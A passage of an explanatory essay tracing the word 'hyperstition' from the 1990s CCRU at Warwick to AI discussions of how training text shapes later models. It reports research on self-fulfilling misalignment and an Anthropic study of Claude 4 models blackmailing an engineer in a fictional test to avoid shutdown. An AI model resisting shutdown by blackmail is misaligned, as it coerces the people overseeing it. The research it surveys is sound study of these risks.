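# Hyperstition: where the concept came from and how language model explorers took it up

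## What is a hyperstition, and why does the word come up in talk about language models?

A hyperstition is a fiction or idea that, by circulating, helps to bring about what it describes. The word arose in the 1990s in the circle of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group of theorists that formed at the University of Warwick in 1995. In an interview in *Hyperstition* (Carstens, 2009), the philosopher Nick Land, a member of the group, gave cyberspace as an example. Cyberspace began in science fiction. Land said the idea helped to attract a rush of investment, which turned it into a working technology that people organise their lives around.

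The word "helps" is essential to the definition, because many stories describe things that later exist, and most of them did nothing to cause those things. Calling cyberspace a hyperstition means claiming that without the stories, less money would have come, or it would have come later or gone elsewhere. Land offered no figures to support this, and telephone and computer companies had their own reasons to build networks.

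The word comes up in talk about AI because language models learn from text, and a good deal of text is about AI. A story about a machine that deceives its makers may end up in the text a company uses to train a real model. Whether the story then affects the model depends on how language models work.

### How a language model produces text

A language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) uses the example of "Once upon a time". Given those words, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, and "there" gets a high one. The program running the model then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Because each pick involves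 chance, the same opening can lead to quite different stories.

The probabilities come from training. Developers first assemble a training corpus, the body of text from which the model learns. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of longer and better material to train models that are small by current standards. The training program runs the model over the corpus and compares each prediction with the actual next token. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, so it is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into probabilities, to reduce the penalty slightly. Many such adjustments produce a base model, a model trained only to predict text. The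 program processes a novel about a murderous computer the same way as a manual for a real one, because nothing in the procedure labels a passage as true or invented.

Base models make awkward assistants because they may well answer a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Companies therefore add post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant with a consistent manner. Tice and colleagues did this with 2.15 million example conversations, and then with 270,000 pairs of answers in which the better answer was marked. *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a September 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an example of the effect. When a user asked an older version of OpenAI's GPT-3 for a random number, its answers varied. The version trained on human feedback answered one wording of the request with 63 almost every time, though nobody had trained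 it to do so.

Post-training narrows what a model will produce. But a chatbot's knowledge of the world still comes mostly from the earlier predictive training, according to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, a forum introduction to a collection of essays on base models. So the training corpus still matters for the assistants people use.

Typing to a chatbot does not change its weights. At every turn, the program feeds the whole conversation back into the model, formatted like a playscript, and the model continues it. Earlier turns can strongly influence later ones, which *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a forum guide to working with models, calls in-context learning. This influence usually ends with the conversation. Shanahan and Singler note two exceptions: newer products can carry a record of old chats into new ones, and companies may add conversations to the training data for a later model,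 which takes weeks or months.

### The training loop

The loop that interests AI people runs as follows. Someone writes about AI, the text enters a training corpus, a later model learns from it and behaves accordingly, and that model's output may enter a further corpus. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies*, an entry in Arb Research's 2025 survey of AI safety work, treats the path from stories to training data to behaviour as a small research field, with somewhere between one and ten people working on it full time. (The compilers spent about two hours on each entry, so the number is rough.)

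People write a lot about AI. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to find AI-related text in their pretraining data, and it flagged 9.3% of the data. The list caught ordinary discussion of AI as well as mentions of hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000, so the figure is a poor measure of how much of the web consists of stories about evil computers.

Such text certainly gets into corpora as well, though outsiders can seldom check for a particular document because companies keep their datasets private. Sometimes a model's output shows that its corpus included such text. GPT-3 tended to get stuck and repeat itself, and its corpus included web pages on which people discussed its predecessor, GPT-2, doing the same. Astral Codex Ten shows a sample in which GPT-3 produced the word "and" on line after line, then switched to a sentence about an essay on how to use GPT-2, because it had learned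 what kind of page usually contains such repetition.

A better documented case comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card (a technical report published with a model) for its model Claude Opus 4. Researchers had published about 150,000 transcripts from an experiment that put an AI model in a fictional scenario involving a chicken producer named Jones Foods. The transcripts went into Claude Opus 4's pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fiction. An early version of the model sometimes referred to Jones Foods as if the company had really been involved in its training, most often when a user included the experiment's distinctive formatting tag or asked about animal welfare. Anthropic trained away most of this behavior and began adding marker strings to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can exclude them from later training data.

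The Jones Foods case covers nearly the whole loop, since a model generated the transcripts. But Anthropic ran some small experiments to see whether training on the transcripts had changed the model's behaviour more broadly, and concluded that this was very unlikely. A model can pick up names, phrases and plots from its corpus without adopting the conduct they depict.

So we need evidence that learning about a behaviour can dispose a model towards it. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as their makers and users intend, call this worry self-fulfilling misalignment. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who writes as TurnTrout, set it out in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). He has also called the phenomenon "pretty hypothetical", in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Tice and colleagues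 tested it directly by training models from scratch on corpora with different AI content. Playing an AI assistant, a base model trained with the AI text left in chose the misaligned option in 45% of test scenarios, compared with 31% for one trained with most of that text removed. This is decent evidence that the link exists in small models answering questions with two options.

The last step certainly happens: model output flows back into the pool of available text. *The world will be Tlön* (von Csefalvay, 2025) cites research that found significant AI-generated content in 5% of new Wikipedia articles, and Wikipedia is a standard part of training corpora. Some developers now also deliberately use one model to write training documents for another. But a tendency won't necessarily grow stronger with each round of training, because filtering, post-training and the volume of other text could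 all weaken it.

### Three claims under one word

People use "hyperstition" loosely. One forum user wrote in a post titled *Hyperstition* that they had to look the word up after seeing it in responses to AI 2027, a much-discussed forecast of rapid AI progress. They took it to mean speaking something into existence, whether by magic, by building a consensus or by ordinary self-fulfilling prophecy. In discussions of AI, the word covers at least three separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

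In the *investment sense* of hyperstition, belief in a future attracts talent and capital that help bring it about. Land's cyberspace example has this form. Von Csefalvay applies the idea to AI, suggesting in a footnote, without offering evidence, that every prediction of artificial general intelligence, including warnings of catastrophe, attracts people who then work to fulfil it. This process doesn't require a model to read anything, and it could also apply to other technologies, such as railways.

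The *training sense* is the claim that published text shapes later models. Nobody has to believe the text, because a novel enters the training data even if every reader knows it is fiction. Hardly anyone disputes the broad version of the claim, that what a model reads in training influences how it behaves. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a 2026 forum post that criticises the company, uses "hyperstition" only for the narrower claim that text about misaligned AI causes models to be misaligned. Shanahan and Singler describe a hopeful counterpart, in which people could publish stories about benevolent AI, companies would collect them along with other training text, and later models would tend to be benevolent too.

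In the *prompt sense*, a fiction in the prompt shapes the current conversation. In March 2024 Shanahan conducted a long role-play with Claude 3 Opus in which the model played Maitreya, the future Buddha in Buddhist tradition. When Shanahan brought up the CCRU, the model described their exchange as a kind of hyperstition, a story that makes itself real in the telling. This is trivially true in one way, since a model continues whatever text it receives. But the role-play didn't change the model's weights, so it had no effect on other people's conversations. The reply also isn't independent evidence, because Shanahan had raised the subject and the model had been trained on text in which other people had written about it.

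The three are easy to confuse. A forum thread, *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, lists the experiment by Tice and colleagues alongside *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series about the race to build advanced AI. The experiment concerns what happens to a model's weights, while any effect the essays had was on investors and governments.

A single event can involve more than one sense. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test scenario to avoid being shut down. They think that the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues the story, which is the prompt sense. Its expectations about what an AI does in such a story come from pretraining, most likely from science fiction, which is the training sense. In one related test, the model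 misbehaved markedly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that it was falling back on what it had learned before post-training. The part about science fiction is more of a guess. A reply in the discussion under *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* suggests that the behaviour came instead from the many stories in which people blackmail each other.

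A stranger example began with conversations between copies of Claude. Andy Ayrey created an AI agent called Terminal of Truths by further training a model on material from those conversations. In 2024 the agent's account on X announced a being named Goatseus Maximus and promised to keep writing about it until it existed. An anonymous user created a cryptocurrency with that name, traders bought it, and in little more than a week the coin had a market value of over 500 million dollars. A tradable coin is much less than the posts had prophesied, but Shanahan and Singler call the episode a vivid illustration of the power of hyperstition. Prompts and training both helped produce the posts, but human buyers made the coin valuable, so the episode is evidence for hyperstition in the investment sense.

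### The explorers and the open questions

Much of this talk comes from explorers, people mostly outside the AI companies who study language models through long, open-ended sessions and publish the results. One of the best known, who writes under the name Janus, worked at the alignment startup Conjecture in 2022 and built Loom, a tool that shows a model's alternative continuations as a branching tree.

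Explaining how the word passed from a small circle of British theorists to language model explorers takes some history: who coined it, what its inventors thought a hyperstition could do, and what the explorers kept or dropped. Other questions are about the models. Janus described a language model as a simulator, which can play out whatever character its text calls for. Does hyperstition follow from that picture, or is it only compatible with it? How much does writing about AI change later AI, after post-training? Did anyone need the new word? Sociologists already had "self-fulfilling prophecy" for an initially false belief that causes behaviour which makes it true, and "performativity" already meant the capacity of words, theories or models to change what they describe.

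## Who coined the word, and how did it spread?

The University of Warwick intended the CCRU to be an ordinary research centre. In 1995 it offered a fellowship to Sadie Plant, a cultural theorist at Birmingham who was close to leaving academia, and promised her a centre of her own. She accepted and brought many of her students with her. The fullest account of what followed is *Renegade Academia* (Reynolds, 2009), a feature the music journalist Simon Reynolds wrote for an American magazine in 1999. The magazine never ran it, and Reynolds posted it online in 2009.

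The group dated its start to October 1995. Plant's main ally at Warwick was Nick Land, a philosophy lecturer who had published one book, on the French writer Georges Bataille. The postgraduates around them included Anna Greenspan, Suzanne Livingston, Mark Fisher, who later became a well-known critic of capitalism, and Steve Goodman, who makes electronic music as Kode9. They read the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari alongside William Gibson's science fiction and Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines and living things. They drew much of their energy from jungle, a fast British dance music of the time. They wrote what they called theory-fiction, using invented characters, documents and events to argue a theory. Land told Reynolds that the group took the novelist William Burroughs as seriously as any theorist, and that Marx was obviously a science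 fiction writer.

In its first year the CCRU held reading groups and seminars, published a journal called Collapse (with three asterisks in front of the name), and organised Virtual Futures 96, a conference that alternated talks with DJ sets. From 1997 it published a second journal, Abstract Culture, in "swarms", each a bundle of five separate essays.

Plant resigned in March 1997, before the university had finished the paperwork for an independent centre, and Land ran the unit for one more year. Andrew Benjamin, the professor in charge of graduate studies in philosophy, told Reynolds that there was no conspiracy. He said that without the paperwork the CCRU had officially never existed, although an office down the corridor had its name on the door. The members thought the philosophers wanted them gone. One philosopher had objected to Livingston's doctoral research by asking what neurology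 had to do with capitalism. Both accounts may well be right, since a department that liked the work could perhaps have got the paperwork finished.

Land's new writing did not count as philosophy in the department's research assessment, and he felt obliged to resign. *Fanged Noumena*, a 2011 collection of his essays, dates his resignation to 1998. The CCRU carried on from an office above a Body Shop in nearby Leamington Spa. In *Communique One* (CCRU, 1998), a message to Reynolds, the group quoted with some relish an institutional ruling that the CCRU "does not, has not, and will never exist".

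When Reynolds visited, diagrams covered the walls. One chart combined the Kabbalah's Tree of Life with the horror fiction of H. P. Lovecraft, and the members explained a numbered spiral to him at great length. They credited the spiral to a Professor Barker, whom Land was reluctant to call imaginary. Plant told Reynolds that she couldn't go along with the number mysticism. The word "hyperstition" appears in documents from this later period, after Plant had left.

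### When did the word first appear?

Most accounts date the word to 1995, and most of those name Land as its inventor. The date is based on an essay that Carstens published in 2010, a year after the interview with Land. The essay gives a four-point definition of hyperstition, beginning with "element of effective culture that makes itself real", and cites Land in "the Catacomic (1995:1)".

The comic's publisher, an art collective called 0rphan Drift that worked closely with the CCRU, gives a different date. The online archive entry for 0rphan Drift's *Meshed Katacomic* describes a full-colour publication from 1999, a sort of warped graphic novel with text by the CCRU. The collective printed 100 copies. It made the comic to go with Syzygy, a joint project at Beaconsfield Arts in London that ran from 26 February to 28 March 1999, according to 0rphan Drift's *Syzygy*. The same four-point definition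 appears in a glossary on the CCRU's web page for Syzygy, except that the glossary has "fictional quantity" where Carstens has "fictional quality".

An earlier comic with nearly the same name may have existed, but Carstens is the only source for it, and Carstens's dates are unreliable. The same essay dates Land's "Meltdown" to 1995, but according to the source list in *Fanged Noumena*, Land presented it at a conference in May 1994 and first published it in Abstract Culture in 1997. The 1995 date for the comic is probably a similar mistake.

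The one dated use from before 1999 is in *Cybergothic Hyperstition* (Carver, 1998), a short piece on the CCRU's website that describes hyperstitions as fictions that nobody can judge true or false because they make themselves real. The year appears under the title, but it deserves some suspicion because Iris Carver is one of the CCRU's invented authors and the group enjoyed confusing people about dates. In *A Short Prehistory of Ccru*, written in 1999, the group professed an antagonism towards stable chronology. It also announced the sale of some of its key concepts to a games company called Abstract Machines, whose web page was on the CCRU's own site.

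Still, 1998 is believable. Carver treats the millennium bug, the expected failure of computers that stored years as two digits, as a future event. *Communique One* also shows that the CCRU first planned the Beaconsfield project for autumn 1998, so it would have been preparing material that year.

The word can't have been prominent for long before then. It does not appear in *Communique One*, where the CCRU defined itself and listed its activities, or in Reynolds's feature, which records much of the group's private vocabulary, including "Gothic Materialism" and "Unuttera". A shorter version of *Renegade Academia* (Reynolds, 1998), which opens with a CCRU communique from November 1997, doesn't have it either. None of the fifteen titles in the first three issues of Abstract Culture contains the word. Those issues came out between winter 1997 and winter 1998, according to the reprint *Abstract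 Culture (Swarms 1–3) + Selections from Digital Hyperstition* (CCRU, 2024). In spring 1999, the CCRU put the word on the cover of a special issue, Digital Hyperstition.

That issue ran to 74 pages and included a glossary, according to *CCRU* (dusan, 2017), an entry on the archive site Monoskop. A post on the public mailing list Nettime provides outside confirmation of the period. The post, *Ccru datastream2* (katasonix, 1999), is dated 17 December 1999 in the list's archive. In it, someone using the name katasonix shared a version of the *Prehistory* in which the CCRU called Digital Hyperstition its latest publication.

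The earliest date supported by a document is 1998, and the evidence becomes solid in early 1999. The word may still turn up in Collapse or in Cyberpositive, a 1995 book by 0rphan Drift that included writing by Plant and Land. Members could also have used it in conversation for years before anyone printed it. The idea was certainly older than the printed word. Land was already describing capitalism as an invasion from the future in the mid-1990s, which may be why people remember the word as being from then. *What's In a Word* (2026), a Torpedo the Ark blog post, still dates Land's development of the term to the middle of the decade.

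### Hyper or hype, Land or the group?

Carstens derives "hyperstition" from "hyper" and "superstition". In *Who's Afraid of (Left) Hyperstitions?*, the theorists Armen Avanessian and Anke Hennig derive it from "hype" and "superstition" instead.

The CCRU's own texts slightly favour "hype". Carver uses "hype, hyping, hyperpropagation" in one sentence. In the *Prehistory* the group described itself as turning into an agency of "cyber-hype", and it later wrote a column called Cyberhype for the magazine Mute, with instalments on the new economy and on irrational exuberance. But its members also put "hyper-" in front of many other words. The CCRU's mock review of Digital Hyperstition has "hyperpunk", "hypersonas" and "hyperplane" within a few paragraphs. The word "hyperstition" probably played on both "hype" and "hyper-" from the beginning.

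"Hype" captures the role of publicity, which "hyper" misses. The CCRU's favourite example was the millennium bug. In 1999 the group argued that even if no computer failed on New Year's Day, the bug had already been a disaster for capitalism because of what companies had spent preparing for it. The bug is a good example of talk about the future having large effects in the present, but a weaker example of a fiction making itself real, since the programming fault existed and much of the money went on repairing it.

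It is harder to say who coined the word, because the CCRU deliberately made the question unanswerable. The glossary with the four-point definition is unsigned. *Communique One* lists "absolute impersonality" among the group's principles, and the mock review casts doubt on every name on the contents page of *Digital Hyperstition*. At least two of those names belong to real people, Steve Goodman and Ron Eglash, an American scholar who published a book on African mathematics in the same year.

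The case for Land is that he led the group when the word appeared and has explained it more often than anyone else. *Fanged Noumena*, a collection of his writings co-edited by a former CCRU member, also includes two texts from Syzygy and an interview with Professor Barker from Digital Hyperstition. This suggests that Land wrote a good part of the material in which the word first circulated, though it doesn't show who coined it.

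Even Carstens, the source for Land's authorship, credits Land only with the definition and says that the CCRU coined the term. Avanessian and Hennig also say the CCRU invented the concept, and Martel, in a University of Chicago dissertation, calls the group hyperstition's founding collective. These writers may be respecting the group's wishes, but no document identifies the person who first used the word. The evidence supports little more than an attribution to the CCRU, probably in 1998. That date makes Plant an unlikely candidate, although she founded the group.

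### From the blog to the art world

Few people would have seen the word in a comic printed in 100 copies or a small-press journal. As the CCRU faded in the early 2000s, its members moved to blogs. On 19 June 2004 Fisher, who blogged as k-punk, announced a new group site in the post *Hyperstition Blog* (k-punk, 2004). The first posts came from the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani and from Linda Trent of "Miskatonic Virtual University". Trent was another CCRU invention, and the name of her university came from Lovecraft. Land, Greenspan and Goodman were due to follow, and Fisher invited anyone else who wanted to contribute to write in. He recommended that newcomers read Lemurian Time War, the CCRU's essay on Burroughs, which a commercial publisher had just printed.

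(The university has since acquired a press. The 2024 reprint of Abstract Culture came from Miskatonic Virtual University Press, which gives its locations as Arkham, Lovecraft's fictional town, and London, Ontario. That is a fiction turning real in a small way, though only because an admirer knew the joke and carried it on.)

Land had dropped out of sight. In their introduction to *Fanged Noumena*, the editors wrote that philosophers had more or less forgotten him within a few years of his resignation, while artists and writers kept reading him. They printed 1,000 copies in 2011 and a second edition the next year. One of the editors, Maya B. Kronic, credited in the book as Robin Mackay, has since said that it set off a new wave of accelerationist thinking. The timing fits, though Kronic also published the book and so is not a neutral source.

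Accelerationism is the view that people who want radical change should speed up the forces that capitalism has released, rather than slow them down as most critics of capitalism want to. Plant and Land had argued for something like it in the early 1990s. In 2013 two younger theorists, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, published a manifesto for a left-wing version that would use capitalism's technology and planning tools to get beyond capitalism. Williams took up hyperstition in an essay that year and credited the CCRU with the idea. In their 2015 book, Inventing the Future, Srnicek and Williams called progress hyperstitional, meaning a fiction that may come true if enough people organise around it.

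Avanessian and Hennig tried to say what makes a hyperstition left-wing. On their account, reactionary hyperstitions spread fear or panic, while emancipatory ones build confidence and cohesion. This test is shaky because nationalist movements also give their members confidence and cohesion, and anyone who warns of a real danger spreads some fear. One of their examples, borrowed from the theorist McKenzie Wark, is the Carbon Liberation Front, an imaginary movement that aims to free carbon from the ground and release it into the air. It's a good joke about the oil and coal industries, but those industries had been releasing carbon for two centuries before Wark named the Front, so it is hard to see what the fiction helped to bring about.

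The art world had been involved from the start. The Arts Council of England paid for Syzygy, where 0rphan Drift made the installation and videos while the CCRU ran workshops. The group's collected writings came out as a book in 2015, and the reviewer in Flash Art's *Ccru* (2015) warned readers against treating the texts as fiction "in any trivial sense of the word". Avanessian and the director Christopher Roth made a film called Hyperstition in 2016. In 2018 the American musician Oneohtrix Point Never named the CCRU's writings as an influence on the song "Black Snow".

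The word lost most of its occult associations as it spread. By November 2025 Julian Bleecker, who researches design fiction (the practice of making objects and documents from imagined futures), was recommending it as a way to think about how widely believed ideas reinforce themselves. HOLO's *Julian Bleecker Traces the Origins of CCRU Coinage 'Hyperstition'* (2025) quotes him on hype, superstition and feedback loops. The quotation doesn't mention time travel or Lovecraft's Old Ones, each of which has its own point in the CCRU's four-point definition.

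### Bitcoin, QAnon and Roko's basilisk

Once the word meant roughly "an idea that makes itself real", commentators could apply it to nearly anything that spreads online. Three applications are common, and some fit much better than others.

The writer Richard Seymour applied the word "hyperstition" to the price of Bitcoin in a Guardian column in December 2021. It fits quite well, because a story about Bitcoin's future value can raise its value now. A bitcoin pays no interest or dividend, so its price depends heavily on what buyers expect later buyers to pay. This is hyperstition in the investment sense, much like the Goatseus Maximus coin.

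In 2023 the media scholars Daniël de Zeeuw and Alex Gekker applied the word to QAnon, the American conspiracy theory about a secret war between Donald Trump and a ring of child abusers. Their paper compares the movement to a live-action role-playing game. The theory did affect events, and some of its followers were in the crowd that stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. But its central prophecy, mass arrests of the supposed abusers, never came true. If a hyperstition has to help bring about what it describes, then QAnon mostly failed to be one.

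Roko's basilisk began in 2010, when a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Roko argued that if a powerful and well-meaning AI exists one day and wants to have existed sooner, it might punish people who had known it was possible but had failed to help build it. People who foresaw the punishment would have a reason to help, so the threat would work on them before the AI existed. By this reasoning, reading the argument puts the reader at risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of it, and the ban made it famous.

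Shuja Haider connected the basilisk with hyperstition in a 2017 essay for Viewpoint Magazine, a left-wing journal. If the argument frightened enough people into building the AI, the story would have helped to produce the machine it describes. Roko's argument works only if the future AI would carry out its threat, and the usual objection is that it would have no reason to, because by then people would already have helped or not. To work as a hyperstition, the basilisk only needs people in the present to believe in the threat and act on that belief. There is little sign that they have. The people and companies building advanced AI have given many reasons for doing so, such as profit, curiosity and the fear that someone worse will get there first, but fear of the basilisk is not prominent among them.

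### Do Land's politics come with the word?

Haider's essay was about artificial intelligence and neoreaction, the anti-democratic movement that Land is now associated with. In 2012 Land published The Dark Enlightenment, a series of online essays that attacked democracy and the belief in human equality. It drew on the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who proposed running states like companies, each under a chief executive. Some readers therefore suspect that anyone who uses Land's vocabulary has also adopted some of his politics.

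Judith Williamson, a professor of cultural history, made a related complaint in the 1990s, long before Land turned to neoreaction. She told Reynolds that the CCRU was guilty of "inevitabilism". She said the exciting talk about flows of capital excused people from moral judgement and left out what human will can achieve. She was criticizing the CCRU as a whole, not only Land. Plant wrote in her book that nobody takes the credit or the blame for large cultural changes, and Fisher told Reynolds that cybernetic theory had made Marx obsolete.

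The history gives some support to people who want to use the word without the politics. The word is over a decade older than The Dark Enlightenment, and Land's views had changed a great deal by the time he wrote it. In an essay from the late 1980s he had argued, as the editors of *Fanged Noumena* summarise it, that a militant feminism could finish what capitalism had only begun and dissolve nationalism, racism and the patriarchal family. Peter Heft, who edited the 2024 reprint of Abstract Culture, wanted to recover this side of the group. He quotes Nicholas Blincoe, who remembers the CCRU as "much more feminist and queer" than its present reputation suggests. Blincoe took his doctorate at Warwick in 1993, two years before the CCRU started, so he may not be the best witness. The journal's early issues are better evidence, since they include cyberfeminist essays and work on Black music and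 science fiction.

Later users also took the word in directions that Land would not have chosen. Srnicek and Williams wanted a world with less work and more public planning. Fisher, by then firmly on the left, was talking about a "steampunk hyperstition" at a workshop on challenging the dominant reality, as Avanessian and Hennig report. Torpedo the Ark counts the xenofeminist writer Amy Ireland among the people who have carried the concept on. (Xenofeminism is a feminism that embraces technology and rejects appeals to nature.)

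This is a good answer to the charge that the word commits its users to neoreaction, but a weaker answer to Williamson. Calling something a hyperstition makes an idea the subject of the sentence, which can easily leave out the people who wrote it down, paid for it or acted on it. Avanessian and Hennig, despite their left-wing aims, write of hyperstitions reorganising the present from the future. To find out whether a story changed anything, a reader has to identify the people involved and ask what each of them did because of it.

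## What did its inventors say a hyperstition does?

The CCRU's glossary for the Syzygy exhibition defines hyperstition in four short phrases, none of which mentions a person, and adds no commentary. The group's other writings help explain the phrases, as do later interviews and essays, although some of the explanations are strange.

### The four-point definition

Most later users kept only the opening phrase, "element of effective culture that makes itself real". "Effective" here means having effects. The phrase covers any story, slogan or image that brings about what it describes by changing what people do. The CCRU's collected writings (2015) include a 2001 message to Maxence Grunier, who had written from France to ask for the group's theories in "newbie's words". The message uses William Gibson's cyberspace as its example, as Land also did.

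This helps explain Carver's remark that nobody can judge a hyperstition true or false. If a forecast will come true only if enough people hear it and act on it, a critic can't yet check it against the facts on the day it appears. It can be checked later, though, and many such forecasts fail.

The next phrase is "fictional quantity functional as a time-travelling device". Simon O'Sullivan, in *Accelerationism, Hyperstition and Myth-Science*, explains this as a vision of the future that goes back and engineers its own history. "Quantity" is a strange word for a story, but the CCRU's mock review of Digital Hyperstition uses "fictional quantities" in a passage about hype and the American stock-market bubble, which suggests a fairly concrete meaning. For example, an analyst's forecast of a company's profits in ten years' time doesn't measure anything yet, but it affects what investors pay for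 shares today.

O'Sullivan treats the "coincidence intensifier" as a side effect of the time loop. Land took the idea more seriously, and in the 2009 interview with Carstens described coincidences as signs of "an alien order of time". Land's example was a Kabbalistic practice of giving each letter a number and adding up the numbers in each word, so that words with equal totals seem to belong together.

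Such matches are inevitable. With A as 1 and Z as 26, a five-letter word can have only 126 different totals, from 5 to 130, and English has several thousand five-letter words. Anyone who looks will find dozens of words that share a total, and will remember the striking ones. A story can also multiply coincidences in a more ordinary way, because people who know it make choices that match it, as when an admirer named a real press after Lovecraft's university.

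The last phrase is "call to the Old Ones", the gods in Lovecraft's horror fiction who are far older than humanity and are waiting to return. Carstens says they can be read as actual entities or as metaphors for the annihilation that awaits every culture. Land explained them with a line from John Carpenter's film *In the Mouth of Madness*, in which a novelist discovers that the horrors in his books have been dictating to him. On Land's account, people think they are making their beliefs real, but to the Old Ones human minds are only incubators.

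The definition starts as a claim about culture and ends as a horror story. The opening phrase, in which a fiction "makes itself" real, connects the two. Most readers take the phrase as shorthand for people making the fiction real, but taken literally it means that the fiction acts on its own, which leads to the Old Ones.

### The numogram, carriers and unbelief

A second definition appeared with the Hyperstition website. When Fisher announced the site in 2004, a commenter called Reza, presumably Negarestani, pointed readers of k-punk to a page called "Polytics: The elements of hyperstition". O'Sullivan quotes the scheme in full. It reads like a list of three tasks for people who want to practise hyperstition: work on the numogram, build a mythos, and reach unbelief.

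The numogram is a diagram of the ten digits. The CCRU paired the digits that add up to nine: 9 and 0, 8 and 1, 7 and 2, 6 and 3, 5 and 4. Subtracting the smaller digit in a pair from the larger gives a digit, and the pair leads to whichever pair contains that digit. So 8 and 1 leads to 7 and 2 (8 − 1 = 7), which leads to 5 and 4 (7 − 2 = 5), which leads back to 8 and 1 (5 − 4 = 1). A CD track list in the glossary has the headings "surge", "hold" and "sink" for these three moves. The other two pairs lead only to themselves, since 6 − 3 = 3 and 9 − 0 = 9.

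In the message to Grunier, the CCRU called this a diagram of time, and the Polytics page says decimal counting hides an occult map. The loop is real, and anyone can check it by hand, but it depends on counting in tens. In base twelve, where the pairs add up to eleven, the same rule produces a loop of five pairs, so people who counted in dozens would have a different map of time. The page stresses that the whole world uses decimal numbers. That is a fair reply if the numogram describes a habit of human culture, but not if it describes the cosmos.

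Mythos is the practice of attributing every idea to an invented speaker. The Polytics page calls these speakers carriers and suggests asking "Who says this?" Professor Barker, for example, carried the numbered spiral, and Iris Carver carried the news about cybergoths. The group's collected writings even include an accuser, Justine Morrison, whose speech claims that the CCRU had used her as a "meat puppet" and that a Microsoft advertisement with a butterfly in it was a message to her. The CCRU replied that no member could remember meeting her and that it was not convinced she existed.

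According to the page, multiplying carriers has the benefit of destroying "identity, authority and credibility". An idea from Professor Barker has to interest readers without help from a famous name, but nobody has to answer for it either. O'Sullivan ran into this problem with Land's neoreactionary blog, which links to writers preoccupied with race. O'Sullivan wondered whether Land was writing through parodic personae, but called this unlikely. The question was fair, because the group had spent years training its readers to ask who is really speaking.

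Unbelief means working with an idea without believing it. A doubter usually waits for better evidence before acting, whereas someone practising unbelief acts anyway and treats every picture of the world as provisional. Martel describes hyperstition in nearly these terms, as superstition that is known not to be strictly true. The CCRU took the idea far enough to tell Grunier that a universe, a religion and a hoax do not differ in principle, since all three involve making something appear and none deserves belief.

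Unbelief describes how the CCRU handled its own ideas, but it fits some cases of hyperstition much better than others. The people who bought the Goatseus Maximus coin did not have to believe in Goatseus Maximus, only to expect that others would buy the coin too. Most of the examples that Land and the CCRU gave, however, depend on somebody's sincere belief, such as that of the pilgrims who go to Jerusalem because they think God chose it.

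### *Lemurian Time War*

The CCRU's essay *Lemurian Time War*, which Fisher recommended to beginners, uses all of these devices. It is written as a report on an informant, William Kaye, who worked in the private library of an occultist named Peter Vysparov. In Kaye's story, a pirate called Captain Mission founded an anarchist colony on Madagascar around 1700. He owned an old illustrated book, *The Ghost Lemurs of Madagascar*, which guided him, and he copied it out by hand. The copy reached Vysparov's library in New York, where William Burroughs opened it in December 1958, fell into a trance and remembered writing it as an old man, which he went on to do in 1987.

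If this were true, nobody would have made the book up, because Burroughs would have got it from Mission's copy and Mission would have got it from Burroughs. Kaye's employers, a secret organisation called the Board, regard the affair as a violation of the order of time and want it sealed off.

Burroughs's story *The Ghost Lemurs of Madagascar* is real. Omni, an American science magazine, published it in 1987, and according to the editor's note the only condition was that it not be too sexual. The CCRU's footnote about this condition looks like one of its jokes but is accurate. Many of the quotations from Burroughs have page references. Vysparov and Kaye are invented, and the CCRU admits that it found no evidence of a trip to New York in 1958. The essay presents Mission as a historical figure, but historians generally think he is a fictional character from an eighteenth-century book about pirates.

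Kaye also argues that fictions make up reality, a theory later writers often quote as the CCRU's own. Kaye defines a fiction as a consistent set of signs that conditions what people perceive, feel and do. Burroughs called the dominant fiction the One God Universe, a story whose power depends on the claim that it is not a story. On this view, a novelist who writes a different world is competing with the existing one. Kaye calls this magic, defined as the use of signs to change reality. That definition also covers ordinary uses of signs, such as issuing a parking ticket.

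Kaye wants to distinguish hyperstition from postmodernism. He says postmodernists think the difference between real and unreal doesn't matter, while practitioners of hyperstition care a great deal about "degrees of realization", meaning how far a fiction has become real. A currency that one village accepts is more fully realized than a currency in a novel, and the dollar is more fully realized than either.

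The theory works for money, borders and reputations, which depend on people treating them as real, but not for continents, as the essay's own footnotes show. In the nineteenth century the zoologist Philip Sclater proposed a lost land called Lemuria to explain why related animals lived on both sides of the Indian Ocean. The theory of continental drift removed the need for it. Occultists such as Helena Blavatsky and Rudolf Steiner adopted Lemuria anyway, and the idea still circulates, but belief has not made the land exist. Another footnote corrects Burroughs's claim that Madagascar split from Africa 160 million years ago, giving the date as 120 million. That correction depends on geological evidence.

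The essay cleverly does what it describes. It invents a past for the word "hyperstition", in which Vysparov's club debated the idea decades before the CCRU existed. It gives its theory a carrier, then practises unbelief by doubting him in the notes. It also plants a coincidence by having Kaye meet the CCRU on 20 March 1999, during the Syzygy exhibition and about when the group's invented cults expected the Old Ones to return (the spring equinox, according to the CCRU's *What Didn't Happen at the Millennium?*). Readers liked the essay and passed it on, which was enough for it to teach many people the word and help turn hyperstition from fiction into a real subject.

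### The millennium bug

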